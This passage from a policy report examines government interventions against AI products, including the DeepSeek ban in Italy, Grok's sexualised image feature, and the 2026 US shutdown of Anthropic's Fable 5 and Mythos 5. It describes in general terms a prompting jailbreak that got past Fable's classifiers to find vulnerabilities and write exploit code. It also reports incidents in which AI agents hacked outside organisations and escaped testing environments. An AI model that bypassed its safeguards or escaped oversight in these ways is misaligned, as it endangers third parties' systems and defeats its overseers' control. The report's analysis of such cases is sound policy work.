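| Website, for new users | Still open, though DeepSeek was limiting registrations because of cyberattacks |
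| Website, for registered users | Still open |
| Copies of the model on other people's computers | Outside the order |

The DeepSeek case differed from ChatGPT's mostly because of the company. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, and Altman wrote that it would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported. DeepSeek's owners were in China and denied that the law applied to them. Disobeying the order is a crime in Italy, but that is a weak threat against people with no business there. An authority in this position needs help from app stores or internet providers.

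No such help would be available for the case in the last row of the table. According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, DeepSeek had published its model for anyone to use and modify. A person in Milan who had downloaded the weights could keep running them after the order, and a company could keep offering the model from its own servers.

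The order applied to the service and not to the model's open weights, but this hardly mattered for the harm the Garante was worried about. A copy running on a laptop in Milan does not send its user's data to China, and an Italian company that hosts the model has to follow the GDPR itself.

The situation would be very different if the danger were in the model itself, for example if it gave reliable instructions for making a weapon. DeepSeek could fix or close its own website but could not change the copies that others already held. Authorities could pursue websites that host the files and companies that build on them, but could not find every private copy. This is the "never" row in the worked example, where approval before release does better if a test can find the danger.

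The ban was still in force in March 2026. About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek separately, according to *Establish, Then Escape?*, and under the Rome court's reasoning the company could halt all their pending fines by opening an office in one EU country.

### Grok's eleven days

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and the chatbot Grok. Before the much more serious case described next, X had faced one urgent intervention over Grok. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts, and within about a month X agreed to stop permanently.

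On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users ask Grok to alter real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a woman's picture with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

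In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of them, one to find images of women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

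The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. It also found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind the Center's estimates.

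The group's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. It also used a broad definition, counting any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Neither count separated pictures people had requested of themselves from pictures made without consent. Still, even a small fraction of these totals would be a very large number of victims. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

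### Who acted, and when

| Date | Who acted | Step | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | India | IT ministry ordered X to fix Grok and report back within 72 hours | 4 |
| 8 January | X | Limited image-making by Grok's account to paying users | 10 |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | 12 |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok | 13 |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X | 14 |
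| 14 January | X | Stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing | 16 |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings over Grok under the Digital Services Act | 28 |
| 2 December | European Union | Ban on such tools began to apply | 338 |

Grok averaged about 270,000 sexualised images a day over the 11 days the campaign group studied, so each day of delay allowed a great deal of harm. X's first limit sharply reduced the number of images. X introduced it six days after India's order and before any country blocked Grok, so it may have acted partly because it expected tougher measures. Its public statements don't show how much that expectation influenced its decision.

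The British and European steps started investigations, which did not by themselves stop any harm. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster and blocked Grok outright. Their blocks kept people in those countries from using it, but could not protect an Indonesian woman from a user abroad who had her photograph. A block also prevents harmless uses of a chatbot. Some governments lifted theirs after new safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

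X's own changes had gaps. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok mostly refused to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The limits at least stopped Grok from publishing those images itself, but users could still save and share them.

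This harm was easy to foresee. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and the Garante had opened an inquiry into deepfakes in 2025 after several reports (Garante Privacy, 2026). Anyone testing a feature that edits photographs of strangers would presumably have tried this use early on. An approver would have been far more likely to catch it than to notice GPT-4o's flattery.

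X also had less reason than OpenAI to withdraw its product quickly. OpenAI's own users complained about the update, whereas Grok's users got the images they requested. The harm fell on the people pictured, some of whom had no connection with the requester. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement over the previous days, without mentioning the images. X's position was close to that of the unregulated firm in Henry and colleagues' model, although X did partly withdraw the feature after a worldwide outcry.

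### From intervention to a prior rule

The European Union responded to this case with a general ban unusually quickly because a suitable bill was already in progress. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the Grok feature appeared, the European Commission had proposed simplifying and delaying parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Members of the European Parliament then asked to add a ban on "nudifier" systems. Negotiators agreed to the ban on 7 May 2026, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked their decision to the outrage over Grok. The amended law entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

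The EU ban covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), nobody may put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to those who use AI systems.

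The second part matters more for a product like Grok, which does many other things and whose maker could deny that undressing people was its purpose. It also requires the maker to install safeguards before selling the system in Europe, so a regulator can now act because they are missing, as with TikTok Lite's risk assessment. In January 2026, regulators had to investigate what Grok had already done to people.

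This is still closer to self-certification than to approval before release, because each company decides which measures are reasonable. A company that judges wrongly may still release a harmful feature, which the authorities will again have to find and stop. Open weights add another difficulty, because users who download an image model can often remove its safeguards. Regulators will have to decide whether a safeguard that is easy to remove counts as reasonable.

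The ban came 338 days after the feature launched, too late to help the women and children in the pictures. Its value depends on how many later products it changes before release. Lawmakers could write the ban because the harm is easy to describe and hardly anyone defends it. A similar rule against GPT-4o's fault would have to define how much agreement with users is too much. That is harder, because a chatbot that comforts a grieving user may be doing what that person needs.

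## The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models about a day after it received a warning, before anyone had shown that the models had caused harm. It had no law written for the purpose, so it used export controls. British and European regulators, by contrast, took two to four weeks to open investigations into Grok's image feature, although its output was public.

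### Voluntary review without a licence

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for well over a year, mainly with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department. Because of Mythos, the White House concluded that it needed a more regular process.

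President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

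Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. The Commerce Department, which shut down Anthropic's models ten days later, had only a consultative role.

The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although many summaries describe it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written before the shutdown, pointed out that the order neither defines these partners nor limits how long they may be the only users. A model could therefore stay restricted indefinitely without anyone formally refusing to release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focused more on the risk that a major developer might decline to take part.

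### Three days on the market

On 9 June, long before the framework was due, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block the model from answering them.

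According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

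Amazon's researchers soon reported one. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service but also competes with the company. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then signed a letter to Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

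The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

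As a technical matter, the shutdown worked completely because Anthropic ran the models itself and obeyed the order. Its other models stayed available, which reduced the damage to customers. But a narrower shutdown was impossible because nobody had prepared for one. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality, which might let it obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

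### What the bypass produced

Amazon's researchers had used a prompting technique that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and called the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

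Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

Fable blocked such requests because Anthropic had given it a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. A classifier can't separate harmless from harmful requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic places Amazon's method in the mildest of three categories of jailbreak, those that only get the model to answer requests within this margin. A more serious kind unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and the most serious is the universal jailbreak.

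Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic did not publish the rate. If one request in 100,000 used the method and the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, 10 million requests would include 100 attempts. The classifier would stop 99 of them and interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for every attempt it stopped.

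The security benefit of the fix is also uncertain. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If the method could do no more than Amazon showed, the fix mainly inconvenienced programmers. The fix was more useful if attackers could have extended the method to reach Fable's stronger abilities.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the shutdown was a mistake. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement would be surprising, because CAISI is part of the department that ordered the shutdown, but only Anthropic has reported it publicly. In late July, Rasser still listed as unclear the technical details of Amazon's claim and whether any third party had validated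 it.

### The case for stopping first

The government's argument doesn't depend on whether those particular vulnerabilities were dangerous. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model behind a barrier. Amazon had shown that part of the barrier could be bypassed, and on the afternoon of 12 June nobody could be sure how much more the same method would give access to. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that what Amazon obtained was available elsewhere, but not what a determined attacker might have obtained next.

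S&P Global (2026) reported the government's fullest public explanation, given in July by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise for the original safeguards, though its researchers may have known less on 12 June than after two weeks of testing.

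The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is harshly critical, but it accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

A simple comparison helps to separate the decision to stop from the length of the stop. Let p be the probability that leaving the model up for one more day leads to a serious attack, H the harm from such an attack, and C the daily loss to users from the shutdown. Another day offline is worthwhile if

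p × H > C.

On 12 June the probability of an attack was uncertain, and the damage could have been very large, since an attack might disable hospitals or payment networks. A stop of a few days therefore seems defensible. But each day of testing that revealed nothing worse should have lowered the estimated probability, while the shutdown probably did more harm to customers as their work fell behind. The eighteenth day is much harder to justify than the first, particularly as Anthropic had said publicly on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match the result.

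C also included a loss of security. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws before attackers found them, and the order cut off their access for two weeks.

As in the earlier worked example, an order issued quickly needs to be reviewed quickly. Italy's order against ChatGPT included such a review, but Kessler described no comparable check in Washington. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but he said that this kind of letter did not need their formal approval, and no interagency review took place.

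### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it in detail. The document was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

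The letter cited two provisions. The first restricts exports for military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This fits better, but the government would still have to show that using Fable involves an export.

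When someone in Toronto sends Fable a prompt, the model stays on its server and only an answer crosses the border. Under the regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, but Fable's users never see the model's weights or source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

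Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone asks the model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access does transfer some of the technology. The Harvard essay argues that this is probably not enough to make access a deemed export, because the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

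The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This could apply to a model that writes attack software, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The government's position was strongest for the foreign Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights, a tiny share of the people affected, because giving them that access probably is a release.

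No court resolved any of this. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal-software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise government decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

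Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers record in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic never sued. HSF Kramer concludes that companies may get a faster result by negotiating than by litigating. That is sensible advice for each company, but when companies negotiate instead of suing, a shutdown of less than three weeks can end before a judge rules on it, and the government remains free to make the same legal claim again.

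### The charge of retaliation

The order came during a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official publicly called Amodei "a liar". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, however, an appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different law.

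Given this history, some observers saw the June order as revenge. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed the suspicion that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. According to the Brennan Center, allies of the administration denied this.

The known facts fit a security scare at least as well as a feud between Anthropic and officials. The warning came from Amazon and went to Bessent. A source in Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Officials lifted the controls soon after Anthropic had a new classifier. Two weeks later they also asked OpenAI, which had no such feud with them, to hold back a model.

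OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. If the Politico report is right, Anthropic had also received a request and turned it down, which could explain the difference in treatment without any wish for revenge. The feud may also have made officials quicker to use the harsher measure. Outsiders can't settle this, because the letter gave no specific reasons and no one can compare Anthropic's treatment with a published standard. Just Security pointed out in June that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would resolve it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

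### GPT-5.6 waits for permission

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly.

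| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Form | Binding licence requirement | Request |
| First users allowed | Over 100 US organisations, for the related Mythos 5 | A small group of trusted partners |
| Wait for general access | 19 days | At least 12 days |
| Possible legal challenge | Lawsuit against the order | No order to challenge |

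No law required OpenAI to wait. As Perez notes, the delay rested on voluntary testing agreements, and Executive Order 14409 provided no legal basis for the Anthropic directive either. OpenAI still had a good reason to agree. If a day's delay before launch costs a developer one unit, and a day offline after launch costs five because customers have already built products on the model, then waiting 12 days costs 12 units and a 19-day shutdown costs 95. Waiting is cheaper if the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 12/95, or about 13%.

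A standing power to intervene can therefore work like approval before release if a shutdown is costly and hard to predict. The developer asks permission first because it can't tell what will trigger a shutdown. A published threshold would weaken this effect, since a developer whose model was clearly below it could release it without asking.

When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the models of companies that did not follow the path in the executive order. Courts could treat such a remark as persuasion or coercion, depending partly on whether releasing a model is speech.

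Anthropic also moved towards prior review. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release. It offered staff and computing power for the tests and promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

Earlier testing would be useful, but it might not have prevented the June crisis. The government had already tested Fable's safeguards, and thousands of hours of testing by all parties had not led anyone to block the launch. Amazon then produced its report of a bypass within three days. Thirty more days of testing might have uncovered that bypass, but another would probably have appeared later, and the government would still have needed a way to judge how serious it was.

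Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first question. Officials could have tested that claim directly, which might have shortened the shutdown. But these companies would be scoring jailbreaks of their own products, so the government would need people who could check the scores. CAISI had about 30 staff and roughly $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. It had still completed more than 40 evaluations.

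### Licensing without a published rule

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the executive order but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

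Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces represent one person's view. He argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can use it, and that this amounts to licensing without authority from Congress. He mainly fears political abuse, in which an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election, or favour a developer in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but a secret process would make such abuse hard to detect.

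The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually disagrees with the Center for American Progress about regulation, reached a similar conclusion. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, yet considers the present system worse in some ways, because under a formal regime created by Congress the government would have to give public reasons, judge specific risks on technical grounds and allow appeals. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a Lawfare essay in which Rozenshtein likewise finds that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

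Cato's article claims that companies that avoid the pseudo-voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic is a poor example of this, because it had taken part in government testing before release and its models were shut down anyway. Other developers may find that more worrying than the threat of retaliation for avoiding tests.

The administration's executive order disclaims the word "licensing", and officials describe their approach as cooperation with industry. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. One senior official defended Lutnick to Axios, saying he was "fixing a problem". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a more favourable view of the order, arguing that any workable mandatory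 system would need a government benchmark able to show when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

Fable 5 returned and GPT-5.6 reached the public only after officials agreed, so release depended on approval in practice, as it does with China's register. The administration is right that no rule requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. China publishes its pass marks, while the American benchmark is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train for it. But the government could publish who decides, how long they have and how to appeal without revealing the test questions.

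Members of both parties in Congress were critical. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. At the same hearing, Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Lawmakers have since proposed several emergency powers with time limits and court review.

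Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to remove the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly" undermined its programme to promote AI exports. HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for suddenly losing American models they depend on. Some foreign customers will presumably keep a second supplier, which would limit the damage from the next shutdown but also weaken Washington's influence.

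### The White House Accord

The administration next announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

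A task force under the accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the companies and set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Semafor called "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

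This is closer to bank supervision than to a licence for each model. Auditors who stay with a company could notice changes that a single review before release would miss, such as weaker safeguards after an update. Auditors who already knew how Fable's classifiers worked might also have been able to check Amazon's claim quickly in June. But each company hires its own auditor. A nonbinding accord also gives the government no new power to act on the auditor's findings, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners acted too late even with such power.

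## Powers written into law and proposed: the EU AI Act and the US bills

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act against general-purpose AI models, and can go as far as having a model taken off the European market. The United States has no comparable law. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, members of Congress, a policy analyst and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed ways to fill the gap.

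### Checks on systems, duties on models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that marks exams, and for the general-purpose models on which companies build many of them. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The maker must check a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace this "conformity assessment" to EU product safety law. In most of the eight areas the maker may assess its own system, so the process is closer to an American carmaker's self-certification than to drug approval.

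The July amendment to the Act postponed these checks to December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm WSGR. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights before using them, and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The Commission was still collecting comments on the form for this assessment in November, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

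Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models need no approval before release, but they must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also tell the Commission when they know they are building one, assess and reduce large-scale risks such as loss of control or help with cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

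Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duties, but Meta has not. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the Commission, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that this assumption fails for AI agents, which act on their own over long periods. In one of their examples, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first trial lost money. A later version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A check based on the second office trial would probably have passed the system.

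Supervision is also divided when a start-up builds an agent on another company's model. National authorities generally supervise the agent, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the model. Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

### From a question to a withdrawal

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out the powers over models, from least to most severe. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants, and the deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before a request and before the later steps.

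Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model when documents don't show whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.

The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission request much more access than most outside testers could expect. It may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do. A developer that could read the test questions in those logs could train its next model to pass them.

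Article 93 then allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*:

- steps to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

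Oddly, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation, but it can request the stronger step of withdrawing the model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it did with TikTok Lite.

Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The threat of such a fine should persuade any company with a European business to comply. It would have little effect on a developer like DeepSeek, which told Italy that European law did not apply to it. A recall also cannot retrieve model weights that have been openly released.

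All this could take months, so the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that points at first sight to a breach. The provision sets no maximum duration and doesn't mention a hearing. Europe's telecoms regulators must let an operator respond and can keep urgent measures in place for at most six months.

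A developer could also challenge the order's legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation itself, under two articles of the Act that let it set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A court might decide that banning a model before any proceedings goes beyond those arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, but a request backed by a fine is weaker than an order.

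### What the AI Office has done so far

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". These are informal talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The office had held them for a year before August and planned to continue or intensify them, keeping its formal powers for when talks were not enough.

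It turned to formal requests fairly soon all the same:

- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.
- By mid-October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
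- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal cases against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Talking to developers first helps because engineers can explain in a meeting a problem that lawyers would take weeks to put in writing, and a small office can't litigate everything. In June only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers received no request in the first round because the office had recently been in close dialogue with them. That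 is a sensible way to save effort if the dialogues produced good answers, but outsiders can't check those answers or see what a developer promised and whether it kept the promise.

Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have written an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. They urge the leaders to ensure full enforcement, in which the Commission's requests would be followed by the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify what developers declare about matters such as computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

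About five months have passed since OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. The Commission needed only days in the TikTok Lite case, because it could point to a missing document. Here it must first show that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers think it doesn't, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

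The exemption covers work before a model goes on the market, so whether it applies may depend largely on which models took part and whether the companies had already released them. It is hard to believe that lawmakers meant to exempt an attack on a stranger's computers because it began as an experiment, but a court may apply the text as written.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI confirmed its incident. The bill would still let developers release models without permission, but the largest developers would have to be able to stop their models, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so.

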